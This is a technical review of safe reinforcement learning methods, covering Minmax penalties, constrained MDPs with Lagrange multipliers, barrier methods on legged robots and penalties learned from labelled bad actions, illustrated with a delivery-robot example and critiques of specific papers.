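If the agent slips with probability 0.25, each action at the start has the other action's effect 25% of the time, and the agent gets stuck in the middle state for a step with the same probability. The cautious action now reaches safety 75% of the time and the risky one 25%, so C is 0.5 and the formula gives −4.

A much smaller penalty is enough for the task itself. Both actions lead to the same two states with the probabilities swapped, so the cautious one is better whenever the middle state is preferable to the unsafe one. Entering the middle state gives a reward of −1, and getting from there to the goal takes 1/0.75 ≈ 1.33 more steps on average, for an expected total of −2.33. The cautious action is therefore better if the reward for entering the unsafe state is below −2.33.

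| Slip probability | Controllability C | Minmax formula | Exact threshold in this task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | −2.5 | −2.11 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | −4 | −2.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | −10 | −2.67 |

### The claim that any milder penalty is unsafe

The 2023 version of *ROSARL* states that any penalty harsher than the formula's makes the best policy safe for every task, and that any milder penalty makes it unsafe for every task. The second claim is wrong, as the paper's own chain shows. With a slip probability of 0.25, the formula gives a reward of −4 for entering the unsafe state. The best policy is still safe with a milder reward of −3, because the cautious action returns −2.5 on average and the risky one returns −2.83.

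The claim fails even more plainly when the best route already avoids the danger. Suppose an agent can step either onto a goal worth 1 or into lava worth 0, and either step ends the episode. D and C are both 1, so the formula gives −1, but the agent would choose the goal even with no penalty for the lava.

In a later version, *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024) define the Minmax penalty as the smallest penalty that leads to safe optimal policies regardless of the task rewards. Under this definition, a milder penalty fails for at least one possible task but may be enough for many others. They also replace the exact formula with lower and upper bounds, and prove that estimating the penalty accurately is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. A designer mainly needs the other half of the original theorem, which states that a penalty beyond the formula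 is sufficient. Neither counterexample affects that half.

### Estimating the penalty during training

An agent rarely knows the diameter D or controllability C of its environment. The 2023 algorithm keeps track of the highest and lowest values it has estimated for any state, where a state's value is the expected return from there onwards. The reward for entering an unsafe state is the lowest estimate minus the highest, or the lowest reward seen so far if that is lower. The reasoning is that collecting Rₘᵢₙ for D steps gives roughly the lowest possible value, and collecting Rₘₐₓ for D steps gives roughly the highest. The rule treats C as 1. In a slippery environment, accidental failures lower the estimated values of nearby states, which makes the penalty larger.

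This feedback can make the penalty grow without limit if the agent keeps returning to irrecoverable states, from which disaster is certain. The value of such a state is close to the penalty. If the highest value is positive, subtracting it from the state's value produces a larger penalty, which lowers the state's value again. An agent that learns to avoid these states will raise the penalty less often.

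Nangue Tasse and colleagues first tested the rule in Lava Gridworld, where the agent had to walk round a wall to a goal without falling into lava. It earned 1 at the goal and lost 0.1 per step. They set the slip probability to 0.25 and compared the learned penalty with fixed lava rewards between −5 and 0. Large penalties lengthened training and small ones produced unsafe policies, while the learned penalty gave a good balance between training time and safety. When the agent never slipped, it consistently avoided the lava with a fairly small learned penalty. The learned penalty grew as the slip probability rose, but failures still became more common because the agent started next to the lava.

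The other two tests used variants of Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. In PointGoal1-Hard, a robot had to reach a series of goals among several hazards, and any collision ended the episode. The three comparison methods were a standard learning algorithm with a fixed reward of −1 for a collision and two algorithms that enforce a limit on unsafe behaviour. Over ten runs, all three earned high returns but crashed often. When the standard algorithm used the learned penalty instead, it crashed far less and still reached goals, but its returns were lower. Part of the reward came from moving towards the goal, so taking longer routes round hazards would probably lower returns.

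The second variant, Pillar, had one large hazard between the robot and its goal. Over five runs, changing the slip probability had little effect on failures or returns. But the layout is simple, so this is weak evidence that the method handles randomness in general.

All three tests end the episode when the agent does something unsafe, and the theory covers only such cases. It doesn't cover a robot that drives through a flowerbed and carries on with its delivery. The method also treats every unsafe state as equally bad, which produces very cautious routes. In the most recent paper, *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026) set the penalty to the difference between the highest and lowest estimated state values. They emphasise that the rule works with any reinforcement learning algorithm and adds no setting for the designer to tune.

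### Changing the reward as little as possible

A designer may also want to avoid any penalty larger than necessary. *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (Banihashem, Singla and colleagues, 2022) treats this as an optimisation problem. The designer knows the environment completely and has a list of allowed actions for each state. The designer must find a new reward function for which every policy within a small margin of the best takes only allowed actions in the states it visits.

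Among the reward functions that meet this condition, the designer minimises

(size of the change to the reward) − λ × (the agent's performance under the original reward).

The size of the change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes over all states and actions. The weight λ sets how much performance matters compared with keeping the change small. Besides adding penalties, the designer may raise the reward for allowed actions.

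A huge penalty on every forbidden action would be enough if the size of the change didn't matter. Finding the smallest change is NP-hard, even when λ is set to zero so that performance is ignored. It is also NP-hard to find a change guaranteed to be within a certain factor of the smallest, and that factor grows almost as fast as the square root of the number of state-action pairs. With 10,000 pairs, it would be close to 100. The problem is hard because the number of acceptable policies can grow exponentially with the number of states. The designer has to choose which of them to make optimal, and the one that needs the smallest change may perform worse than another.

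The problem becomes manageable when actions don't affect which state comes next, because the designer can then treat each state separately. Suppose the best allowed action in a state earns 2 and a forbidden one earns 6. The smallest change lowers the forbidden action's reward to 4 and raises the allowed action's reward to just above 4. Together, these changes have a size of about 2.8 by this measure, whereas lowering only the forbidden action's reward, by 4, has a size of 4.

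Most reinforcement learning problems don't have this property, since an agent's actions usually affect where it goes next. For these problems, Banihashem and colleagues prove bounds on the best achievable result and offer a search procedure that finds good solutions but doesn't guarantee they are the best. The procedure also needs a full model of the environment, which designers who train agents by trial and error tend to lack.

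### Moving a penalty to another environment

The size of penalty needed depends on the scale of the rewards, how long the agent benefits from misbehaving and how random the environment is. In the original garden, a penalty of 5 is enough to protect the flowerbed. If the designers double every other reward, the robot earns 8 more by taking the direct route than the detour, so a penalty of 5 is too small. It is also too small if the rewards stay the same but the robot moves to a garden where the detour takes 12 steps, or if the ground is wet.

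Designers often have to guess how large a penalty must be. *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2023) ranks bad behaviours and multiplies the penalty by a large enough number at each level, so that worse behaviour always receives a larger penalty. The paper notes that the exact number needed isn't available to the learner, and suggests estimating it from experience, making it very large or choosing it by rule of thumb. A very large multiplier soon makes penalties too large, since a multiplier of 100 makes a penalty two levels up 10,000 times as large.

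*Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Honari, Ghafarian Tamizi and Najjaran, 2024) combines the bound of Thomas and colleagues with a learned estimate of future danger. Its method scales down positive rewards as the estimated danger rises, and it also applies the fixed penalty for unsafe states. In seven simulated robot environments, the method had considerably fewer safety violations than six others, with competitive or higher returns. But the designer still sets a level of "aggressiveness" for each task, which determines how much the agent favours performance over safety.

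A suitable safety weight can vary greatly from one robot to another. For the competing methods, Thomas and colleagues selected a weight for each robot from 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. With a Lagrangian method, which adjusts its penalty to keep risk below a limit, they chose 1,000 for two of the robots and 1 for the other two, although all four earned their reward by moving forward.

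## Can a limit on the behaviour replace a hand-set penalty?

Designers often know how much of a behaviour they can accept but not which penalty would reduce it to that level. The owner of the flowerbed might tolerate tyre marks after half of all deliveries. Designers can state such a limit directly and let the training algorithm search for the penalty.

### The constrained problem

Researchers call this setting a *constrained Markov decision process*. At each step the agent receives a reward and, separately, a *cost*, which is usually 1 if the agent has just done the undesirable thing and 0 otherwise. The designer chooses a limit d, and the algorithm looks for a policy that will

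maximise the average return, subject to average cost per episode ≤ d.

A designer who wants to restrict several behaviours can give each its own cost and limit.

The most common method merges the two parts into one expression, the *Lagrangian*:

average return − λ(average cost − d).

The number λ (lambda), which cannot fall below zero, is the *Lagrange multiplier*. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expression and λ to decrease it. If a policy breaks the limit, the bracket is positive, so raising λ lowers the expression without bound. If a policy respects the limit, the expression is lowest at λ = 0, where it equals the policy's return. The policy that maximises the expression's lowest value over λ is therefore the one with the highest return within the limit.

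For any fixed λ, the term λd is the same for every policy, so the agent simply trains on the reshaped reward r − λc, where c is the cost of the step. The multiplier is thus a penalty weight. The limit affects the agent only through the rule that updates this weight:

new λ = max(0, λ + k(measured cost − d)),

where k sets the size of each adjustment. The weight rises while the agent breaks the limit and falls while it stays below. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned price of violating the constraint.

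### The update in the garden

Suppose that the delivery robot may enter the flowerbed on at most half of its deliveries (d = 0.5), that k = 3, and that the robot fully learns the better route before each update.

| Round | λ | Return over the flowerbed | Return round the flowerbed | Route taken | Entries per delivery | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 2 | Over | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 2 | Over | 1 | 3 |
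| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | Over | 1 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 2 | Round | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | Over | 1 | 4.5 |

From here the weight alternates between 3 and 4.5, and the robot changes its route every round. With a limit of zero, the weight would go from 0 to 3 to 6 and stay there, because at 6 the robot would avoid the bed and meet the limit exactly.

When doubled rewards or a longer detour make a fixed penalty too small, the same rule keeps raising the weight until the detour gives the agent a higher return than the penalised behaviour. Nobody has to recalculate the weight by hand.

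### When a limit is more than a penalty

With a limit of zero, the search for λ finds a penalty the designer could have set by hand, since any fixed penalty above 4 has the same effect. But with a limit of one entry in two deliveries, the best policy takes each route half the time, for an average original return of (6 + 2)/2 = 4. No fixed penalty guarantees this mixture. The robot always crosses the bed if the penalty is below 4 and never does if it is above 4. At exactly 4, it is indifferent between the routes, so an even split earns no more than any other mixture.

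The best policy under a limit may therefore have to choose at random, which is never necessary when an agent only maximises its return. A designer could get the right mixture from the table by keeping the policies from rounds 4 and 5 and picking one at random before each delivery. If the designer kept only the last policy, the robot would either always cross or never cross.

Limits can also be too strict. On the wet ground described earlier, the robot skids into the bed on half of its detours. If the owner allows one entry in four deliveries, the robot can comply only by sometimes staying in the depot. Its best policy is to stay there in half of its episodes and take the detour in the rest, which gives an average return of −9. This policy corresponds to a penalty weight of 44, and any fixed penalty above 44 keeps the robot in the depot permanently.

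### Limits on simulated robots

*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) was an early demonstration with neural networks. Its algorithm updates the penalty weight λ much more slowly than the policy, so the agent has nearly adapted to one penalty before the next change. The paper proves that the algorithm converges to a policy within the limit, assuming training can't get stuck at a policy that breaks the limit.

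They first tested the algorithm in a small grid where a rover must reach a goal without hitting rocks, and shorter paths are riskier. With the allowed chance of a crash set at 1% or 50%, the algorithm learned faster and more steadily than a standard Lagrangian method. They then trained six simulated robots to move while keeping average motor torque below 25%, and compared this limit with fixed penalty weights. Each cell below gives the final torque and return.

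| Robot | No penalty | Fixed weight 0.1 | Fixed weight 100 | Limit of 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94 | 32.8%, 17 | 2.4%, 12 | 24.0%, 73 |
| Walker | 24.6%, 3,364 | 13.6%, 824 | 17.8%, 266 | 25.2%, 592 |
| Hopper | 31.5%, 2,611 | 15.7%, 866 | 14.3%, 329 | 26.0%, 1,139 |
| Humanoid | 28.6%, 617 | 28.5%, 1,152 | 30.5%, 119 | 24.3%, 606 |
| Half-cheetah | 37.8%, 2,990 | 13.9%, −0.4 | 13.9%, −2.4 | 26.7%, 1,547 |
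| Ant | 36.7%, 1,313 | 16.6%, 1,012 | 16.7%, 957 | 15.2%, 1,032 |

None of the fixed weights tested suited every robot. A weight of 0.1 left the ant with most of its return but stopped the half-cheetah from moving forward at all, while the swimmer still used too much torque. The limit did better on the half-cheetah and the swimmer, although three of the six robots finished slightly above the 25% limit. It clearly failed on the walker, which met the limit without any penalty and earned more than five times as much that way. Tessler and colleagues also tried a fixed weight of 0.00001, which barely restrained any robot, but they tried nothing between that and 0.1. A finer search might have found better fixed weights.

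*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) reported a larger test and introduced Safety Gym, the set of simulated tasks that ROSARL later adapted. The test used 18 environments in which one of three robots had to reach goals, press buttons or push a box among hazards. Each episode lasted 1,000 steps, and the limit was an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode. The researchers measured the final return, the final excess over the limit and the rate of unsafe steps over all of training.

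Researchers added a Lagrange multiplier to two standard learning algorithms, PPO and TRPO, and compared the results with ordinary PPO, which ignored the costs. PPO with a multiplier had only 2.6% of ordinary PPO's excess cost over the limit, but earned 24% of its return. TRPO with a multiplier had 1.8% of ordinary PPO's excess and 33% of its return. A third method, which solves a small constrained problem at every update, kept 78% of the return but had 59% of the excess.

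Some robots did much worse at their tasks than the averages suggest. The four-legged robot learned to walk when it had no limit, but with a multiplier it earned 0% of the ordinary return under PPO and 5% under TRPO. It kept within the limit largely by not doing its task. Some loss was inevitable because the hazards lay between the robots and their goals. Ray and colleagues did not test fixed penalties, so their results don't show whether a good hand-set weight would have lost less.

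### Hand-set weights and limits in games

*Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2021) compared limits on behaviour with hand-set penalties for video game characters. The agent had to reach a goal in an arena while looking at a marker at least 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99% of the time.

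They first tried to get this behaviour with fixed penalties. They tested seven weights for each requirement, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and trained one agent for every combination of weights.

| Requirements | Combinations trained | Agents that met the requirements and did the task well |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | Many |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

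Looking at the marker hardly interferes with walking to the goal, so the agent met that requirement at every weight. Lava lies in the way of the goal, and the agent walked through it when the weight was low and neglected the goal when the weight was high. Each further requirement multiplies the number of weight combinations by seven and leaves fewer acceptable policies to find.

Roy and colleagues gave each step a cost of 1 if the agent showed the behaviour and 0 if it didn't, so each limit is the largest share of steps on which the agent may show that behaviour. A designer can set a limit such as "in lava at most 1% of the time" without a trial run. Other researchers, who used costs on an arbitrary scale, had to train an unconstrained agent first to learn which limits made sense.

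In five training runs per limit, the agent met each limit when it was the only one imposed. But when the agent faced five at once, including limits on speed and on time off the ground, it met them all and failed the task entirely. It had settled into a trivial behaviour that it could not leave without temporarily breaking a limit. Roy and colleagues solved this by also requiring the agent to reach its goal in 99% of episodes. While the agent fell short, the algorithm also raised a multiplier for success, which it used to increase the weight of the main reward. The agent then met all five limits and completed the task.

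Roy and colleagues also had to stop the multipliers from growing too large. To show why, they gave an agent an impossible limit, never touching the ground, and replaced it with a feasible one after 7.5 million steps. The ordinary multiplier kept growing until learning collapsed. They kept training stable by rescaling the weights of the task and all the limits so that they always added up to 1.

The method also worked in a much larger world with buildings, mountains and pads that throw the agent into the air. There the agent had to stay within four limits and succeed 80% of the time, and training took up to 50 million steps.

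The comparison favours limits, but the hand-weighted agents had one run of 3 million steps per combination, while the agents with five limits had 10 million steps. Longer training might have prevented some of the 343 failures. The limits also did not work together until the researchers changed how strongly the task itself counted, so some of the balancing they had hoped to avoid returned in another form.

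### The same limits on different legged robots

Limits should be easier to move between robots than penalty weights if a limit describes acceptable behaviour and a weight depends on the scale of the rest of the reward. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* on six four-legged robots and one two-legged robot, weighing between 11 and 135 kilograms. Earlier walking controllers often needed ten or more reward terms, and engineers could spend months weighting them. Kim and colleagues kept three reward terms, for following speed commands, saving torque and moving smoothly, and turned the rest into 11 limits.

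Some limits apply to the share of time spent in an undesirable state. For example, body parts other than the feet may touch the ground in at most 2.5% of time steps. Other limits apply to an average physical quantity, such as the speed at which a foot slides while on the ground.

Kim and colleagues did not use a Lagrange multiplier, which they considered unstable and sensitive to its starting value. They used a *logarithmic barrier*, which adds

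log(d − average cost) / t

to the objective for each limit, where t is a setting. Differentiating this term shows that it acts like a penalty weight of 1/[t(d − average cost)]. The weight is small while the robot is well inside the limit and grows without bound as the margin shrinks to zero. A robot that starts outside the limit would have no defined value, so the algorithm temporarily sets the limit just above the current cost and tightens it as the robot improves.

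All seven simulated robots learned to walk over rough terrain while staying within every limit. The only reward weight the researchers changed between robots was the one for torque. They took the limits on joint speed and torque from each robot's description file and kept many other limits the same across robots. Some limits depended on the robot's body. The feet had to clear the ground by 7 centimetres on a large four-legged robot, 5 on a small one and 15 on the two-legged one. An engineer can measure these on the machine, which is easier than guessing how much a penalty should count.

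Kim and colleagues then transferred two controller designs tuned for one robot, Raibo, to Anymal C, which weighs twice as much and has differently shaped legs. One design used limits and the other used a conventional reward of 12 terms. With the conventional reward, Anymal C followed commands poorly and swung its hips far from their intended position, because the penalty that had prevented this swing on Raibo was now too small relative to the other terms. The version with limits kept its style of movement, but in a variant that matched the conventional controller's accuracy on Raibo, the error in following commands rose from 0.367 on Raibo to 0.547 on Anymal C. The direct comparison covers only this pair of robots.

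Two of the robots walked outdoors with the trained controllers. In about 25 minutes of sensor data from Raibo, the joints went outside their allowed ranges of angle, speed and torque at rates of 0.7%, 0.1% and 0.2%. The limit for each was 2.5%.

The barrier's parameter, t, still needs tuning. When t was ten times smaller, Raibo stayed far inside its limits but followed commands less well, and when t was ten times larger, Raibo broke some of its limits. However, the same value worked for all seven robots, so the researchers only had to find it once.

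### A weight that oscillates

The problem with the robot that changed its route every round also occurs in practice. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, observed that the usual multiplier oscillates and overshoots, which makes agents break their limits during training. The update adds up past excesses, so λ keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, even if the cost is falling fast. λ comes down only after the agent has spent time below the limit.

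Thermostats and other controllers can have the same problem, and Stooke and colleagues borrowed the remedy engineers use. They added one term that responds to how far the behaviour currently exceeds the limit and another that responds to how quickly the behaviour is changing. These terms damp the swings, and the resulting method achieved the best performance on Safety Gym at the time.

The sum of past excesses can still cause trouble because it grows rapidly if the limit is tight and the agent starts out unsafe, as *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) points out. After 20 updates with an excess of 10 each, the sum is 200. The paper replaces the sum with a weighted average, which in this case could never exceed 10. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still warns of oscillation and mentions work from 2026 on more responsive controllers.

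None of these rules would stop the delivery robot from switching between routes if it always took the better one, because its behaviour jumps from one extreme to the other as λ passes 4. The rules can help agents whose action probabilities change gradually, as happens in many learning algorithms.

### Rare bad episodes

A limit on the average amount of bad behaviour still allows that behaviour to be concentrated in a few episodes. In Safety Gym, an agent with no unsafe steps in nine episodes and 250 in the tenth meets the limit of an average of 25 per episode.

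Designers can respond by limiting something else, and Ray and colleagues mention two options. A *chance constraint* limits the probability that an episode's total cost reaches some level. A limit on the *conditional value at risk* caps the average cost of the worst episodes, such as the worst 10%. For this agent, that average is 250.

The two options can favour opposite policies. In the earlier example, robot A entered the flowerbed once on every delivery, and robot B entered it twenty times on one delivery in ten and never on the others. A chance constraint that allows entries on at most 10% of deliveries accepts only B, while a limit of one entry on average over the worst 10% of deliveries accepts only A. The quantities they limit are also harder to estimate than an average over all episodes when the episodes that matter are rare.

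### The behaviour must still be measurable

A multiplier can adjust the weight of a penalty, but it needs a cost function to multiply. If that function doesn't count some of the bad behaviour, the agent can stay within its limit and still misbehave.

A limit on the share of steps in the flower bed also has the weakness described earlier, because extra steps outside the bed lower the share without saving any flowers. If the garden's owner allows 20%, the robot may drive over the flowers on eight out of nine deliveries, since eight direct routes and one detour take 40 steps, eight of them in the bed.

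Ray and colleagues discuss the objection that constraints only move the difficulty of specifying good behaviour from the reward to the costs. They reply that designers can learn costs from human data, as they can rewards. They also conjecture that a learned cost would transfer better to new tasks, since a rule against hitting people applies whatever a robot is building, whereas a reward for assembling one product may be useless for another. The results with legged robots give this some support, but in those experiments the robot's body changed while the task stayed the same, and engineers wrote every cost by hand.

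## Can a penalty be learned from examples of bad behaviour?

Designers who can't write a cost function may still be able to point to actions that look wrong. Two methods from 2023 learn a penalty from such examples. Carmel and Katz use single actions labelled by an expert, while *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues) uses short stretches of behaviour.

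### From labelled actions to a penalty

Carmel and Katz start with an agent that has learned its task under the original reward. They record what it does and label each state-action pair as desirable or undesirable. An algorithm then fits a *decision tree* to the labels. This is a series of yes-or-no questions where each answer leads either to another question or to a label. For the delivery robot, the first question might be whether the robot is about to move forward, and the next whether there are flowers ahead.

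Tests on raw inputs are often uninformative. Aurora, the congestion controller, receives readings from the ten most recent time steps, and a single reading doesn't show whether the connection is getting better or worse. The expert therefore writes a *grammar*, a set of functions that turn raw inputs into more useful quantities. Aurora's grammar includes single readings, differences between readings, the signs of those differences, averages of two or three readings, and the agent's action. Applying these functions to the ratio of packets sent to packets acknowledged produces 70 quantities for the tree to test.

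An engineer then reads the tree to see what the bad cases have in common, and corrects it if the labels were inaccurate or missed something. After that, the agent trains again. Whenever the tree flags an action, the reward r for that step changes to

αr if r is zero or positive, and r/α if r is negative,

where α (alpha), the *reward modifier*, lies between 0 and 1. A value of 1 changes nothing, and smaller values are harsher. In the pseudocode that Carmel and Katz printed, the tree appears to judge the current action while the scaled reward belongs to the previous one. If the experiments ran that way, each penalty fell one step too early, but this may only be a slip in the listing.

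Finally, they suggest training agents with several values of α and keeping the one that earns the most reward. This works when misbehaviour earns no reward, but defeats the purpose when it does. The delivery robot earns 6 with α = 1 and at most 6 with any smaller α, so its designers would keep the robot that drives through the flowers.

### What scaling does to different rewards

On the short route, the step into the flowerbed has a reward of −1 and the other three steps add up to 7. With the modifier, the route returns 7 − 1/α. The detour returns 2, so the robot switches to it only if α is below 0.2. At α = 0.5 the short route still returns 5, and at α = 0.25 it returns 3.

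This threshold depends on when the robot receives its reward. Suppose the designers stop subtracting reward for each step and instead give a reward of 10 minus the number of steps when the robot arrives. The two routes still return 6 and 2, but the step into the flowerbed now has a reward of zero, so no value of α keeps the robot out of the flowerbed.

Adding a constant to every reward also changes the penalty. In a task with a fixed number of steps, such a constant makes no difference to which policy is best. With α = 0.1, however, it changes the penalty for a flagged step that originally had a reward of −1:

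| Constant added to every reward | Reward for the flagged step | Reward after scaling | Size of the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −2 | −20 | 18 |
| 0 | −1 | −10 | 9 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The penalty can never exceed the reward when the reward is positive, but it grows without limit as α approaches zero when the reward is negative.

In Snake, the reward is −1 for moving away from the apple and 10 for eating it. With α = 0.1, the reward for a flagged move away becomes −10, enough to cancel the reward for eating an apple. If the apple lies diagonally ahead, a turn can bring the snake closer and earn a reward of 1. If the tree also flagged that turn, the penalty would reduce its reward by only 0.9. Subtracting a fixed amount from the reward for each flagged step would avoid these differences.

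### The three case studies

The traffic agent controls a junction with eight lanes and chooses one of four combinations of green lights at each step. Its input is 80 yes-or-no values showing whether each of the ten segments in each lane contains cars. Carmel and Katz labelled an action undesirable if it gave the green light to empty lanes while cars filled the two segments nearest the junction in another lane. In Aurora, the undesirable actions were cuts to the sending rate when the network was clear, and in Snake they were turns away from the apple when no obstacle was nearby.

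| | Aurora | Traffic lights | Snake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs labelled undesirable | 11,000 | 14,000 | 3,500 |
| Pairs labelled desirable | 11,000 | 82,000 | 18,000 |
| Values of α, including 1 | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Models per value | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Fall in the share of undesirable actions | About 60% | About 89% | About 93% |
| Task reward | Held steady or rose | Rose | Fell by about 1.5% |
| Extra training time | Up to 38% | About 11% per episode | About 1% |

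In all three cases, undesirable actions became rarer as α fell. This is better evidence that the penalty worked than a single comparison of penalised and unpenalised agents would be. The changes in reward are harder to judge because, with only three to five models per setting, a difference as small as 1.5% could be due to chance.

The figure for extra training time in the traffic case is too low because it covers only a single episode. Models with a low α also needed 30 to 40 more iterations to settle, in an experiment that ran each model for 100 iterations.

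### Why removing bad behaviour raised the reward

Aurora's original reward explains why the penalty cost it nothing. Jay, Rotman and colleagues (2018), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control*, trained Aurora on

10 × throughput − 1,000 × latency − 2,000 × loss,

with throughput in packets per second, latency in seconds and loss as the share of packets that receive no acknowledgement. On a clear link with a latency of 0.05 seconds, a sender at 100 packets per second earns 1,000 − 50 = 950. In their design, an output of −1 cuts the sending rate by about 2.4%, which lowers the reward to about 926. The sender gains nothing in return, because latency is already at its minimum and there is no loss to reduce.

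Slowing down on a clear link is therefore unrewarded misbehaviour. The original reward discourages it, but only by about 24 points out of 950, which an agent can easily miss among the other changes in a network. If Carmel and Katz kept the same reward, a modifier of 0.1 would cut the reward for slowing down from 926 to about 93. The penalty would then discourage slowing down about 35 times as strongly as the original reward does.

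The behaviours in the other two cases, as described earlier, mostly earned the agent nothing either.

Carmel and Katz did not try their learned penalty on another fault in Aurora, taking bandwidth from other senders, which would have been a harder test. Jay and colleagues had trained Aurora on links with a single source of traffic, and they asked whether it could learn to share a link fairly. Its reward has no term for other senders' share. On a busy link, an agent can raise its own throughput by taking bandwidth from others, so the reward probably encourages this misbehaviour. *Scenario-Assisted Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tried to stop Aurora from becoming a "bandwidth hog" that keeps raising its sending rate. Its method has engineers write small executable scenarios, each describing a behaviour they want or forbid.

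They also don't state whether they measured task performance with the original reward or the reshaped one. For Aurora and the traffic lights, the conclusion holds either way. The modifier can only lower a reward, so a penalised agent's original reward is at least as high as its reshaped reward. If its reshaped reward matched or beat the unpenalised agent's reward, its original reward did too. In Snake, the 1.5% loss could include the penalties themselves, in which case the agent played almost as well as before, or even better.

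### Labels that came from a rule

Carmel and Katz used explicit rules to select the bad examples for the traffic lights and Snake, as with Aurora. A program can check such rules during training and apply the penalty without a tree. Carmel and Katz did not compare this direct penalty with the learned one, which would have shown how much worse the learned penalty performs.

An expert without a rule would have to label examples by hand. At five seconds each, the 22,000 pairs for Aurora would take about 30 hours and the 96,000 for the traffic lights more than 130. The expert would probably also make mistakes and contradict earlier labels. The experiments don't show how few labels would be enough or how many errors the tree could tolerate.

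Even a rule can mislabel actions. Carmel and Katz treated the network as almost free of packet loss if the ratio of packets sent to packets acknowledged stayed below 1.2 in all ten readings. At a ratio of 1.2, about 17% of packets are unacknowledged. Jay and colleagues trained Aurora with random losses of at most 5%. Losses close to the threshold would therefore more likely come from congestion, in which case slowing down would be right.

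The labels also required low latency, but the tree checked only the packet ratio and the agent's action. When a network starts to fill up, packets can queue for some time before any are lost. An agent that slowed down then would be acting sensibly, but the tree could flag it unless the packet ratio had also risen. The tree classified more than 99.5% of the pairs correctly, which suggests that such cases were rare among the examples, but they may be more common once a retrained agent sends data faster. Carmel and Katz presume that some misbehaviour remained in Aurora because it was so common to begin with, though false alarms may have contributed.

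False alarms matter more as training succeeds. Suppose a tree classifies 99% of bad actions and 99% of good ones correctly. If the agent misbehaves on 10% of its steps, about one flag in twelve is wrong. Once misbehaviour falls to 1% of steps, half of the flags are wrong, so half of the penalties discourage good actions.

### Does the tree explain the behaviour?

Carmel and Katz also claim that engineers can read the tree to understand what went wrong. Aurora's tree classified any increase in the sending rate as desirable. It classified a decrease as undesirable if four of the readings were below 1.195 and the average of three was below 1.2. Carmel and Katz concluded that the tree had found thresholds separating good network conditions from bad ones. But they had used the 1.2 threshold to select the examples, so the tree recovered a rule they already knew. It is still an open question whether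 engineers could discover an unknown rule this way.

The larger trees are hard to read in full. The one for traffic lights was ten questions deep, so Carmel and Katz read the top three levels first and then followed some paths further down. These showed that the tree checked whether cars were near the junction and whether their lane had a green light.

The grammars for Snake and the traffic lights were swapped to test how much the grammar matters. With the Snake grammar, the traffic tree doubled in depth to 20, and its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on good and bad actions) fell from over 99% to 98%. The Snake tree also became deeper and less accurate with the traffic grammar. Its first split tested whether the average of two values was zero, an indirect way of checking whether the apple was above or to the right of the snake.

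A poor grammar thus made the trees harder to read but barely affected the accuracy of the traffic tree. Carmel and Katz do not report retraining any agents with the swapped trees, so the effect on misbehaviour is unknown. They also judged readability themselves and left a blind trial with other people for later.

### The comparison with VIPER

For comparison, Carmel and Katz chose VIPER, an algorithm that copies a trained neural network into a decision tree. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama designed it in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) because mathematical proofs about a tree are much easier than proofs about a network. VIPER lets its current tree control the agent and records which action the network would have chosen in each state the agent reaches. It then fits a new tree to all the examples so far and repeats. States where the worst action would lose a lot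 of return appear more often in the training data, so the tree learns to be accurate in those states.

Bastani and colleagues used VIPER to obtain a decision tree that plays a simplified version of Pong, and tried to prove that the tree never loses. Their checker found a case in which it lost, and they fixed this by making the paddle slightly longer. VIPER makes such faults easier to find, but it has no step for removing a behaviour the network already has.

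At the traffic junction, both VIPER's tree and the penalised agent earned more reward than the original network. The penalised agent took the fewest undesirable actions, followed by VIPER's tree and then the original network. VIPER therefore reduced the misbehaviour without any penalty, possibly because some of the network's mistakes were irregular and the simpler tree didn't reproduce them. That would fit with the misbehaviour earning no reward.

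Carmel and Katz contradict themselves about whether VIPER or their own method earned higher rewards. They write that VIPER performed comparably and even slightly better in traffic, but at the end of the same comparison they write that their own method earned higher rewards in both traffic and Snake. They also report that the penalised agent slightly outperformed the original in Snake, whereas their first experiment found a loss of about 1.5%. These two Snake results could both be true if the first experiment used the reshaped reward and the second used the original reward.

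Their trees were also smaller than VIPER's, with 511 nodes against 3,139 for the traffic lights and 211 against 241 for Snake. But VIPER's tree chooses every action the agent takes, while theirs only decides whether an action is bad. After retraining, the agent is still a neural network, and the small tree doesn't explain its choices. VIPER also sets a low standard for readability. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that VIPER disregards interpretability and grows trees with many nodes, and *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that its trees don't achieve the best trade-off between size and performance.

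Carmel and Katz say they did not test more methods from safe reinforcement learning because those methods need a precise definition of the bad behaviour and aim to eliminate it completely. Neither reason is convincing here. The labelling criteria could have served as the definition, and methods that impose a limit, as Tessler and colleagues did on motor torque, let the designer choose how much of the behaviour to tolerate. Carmel and Katz could have tested a fixed penalty or a limit on the same three tasks.

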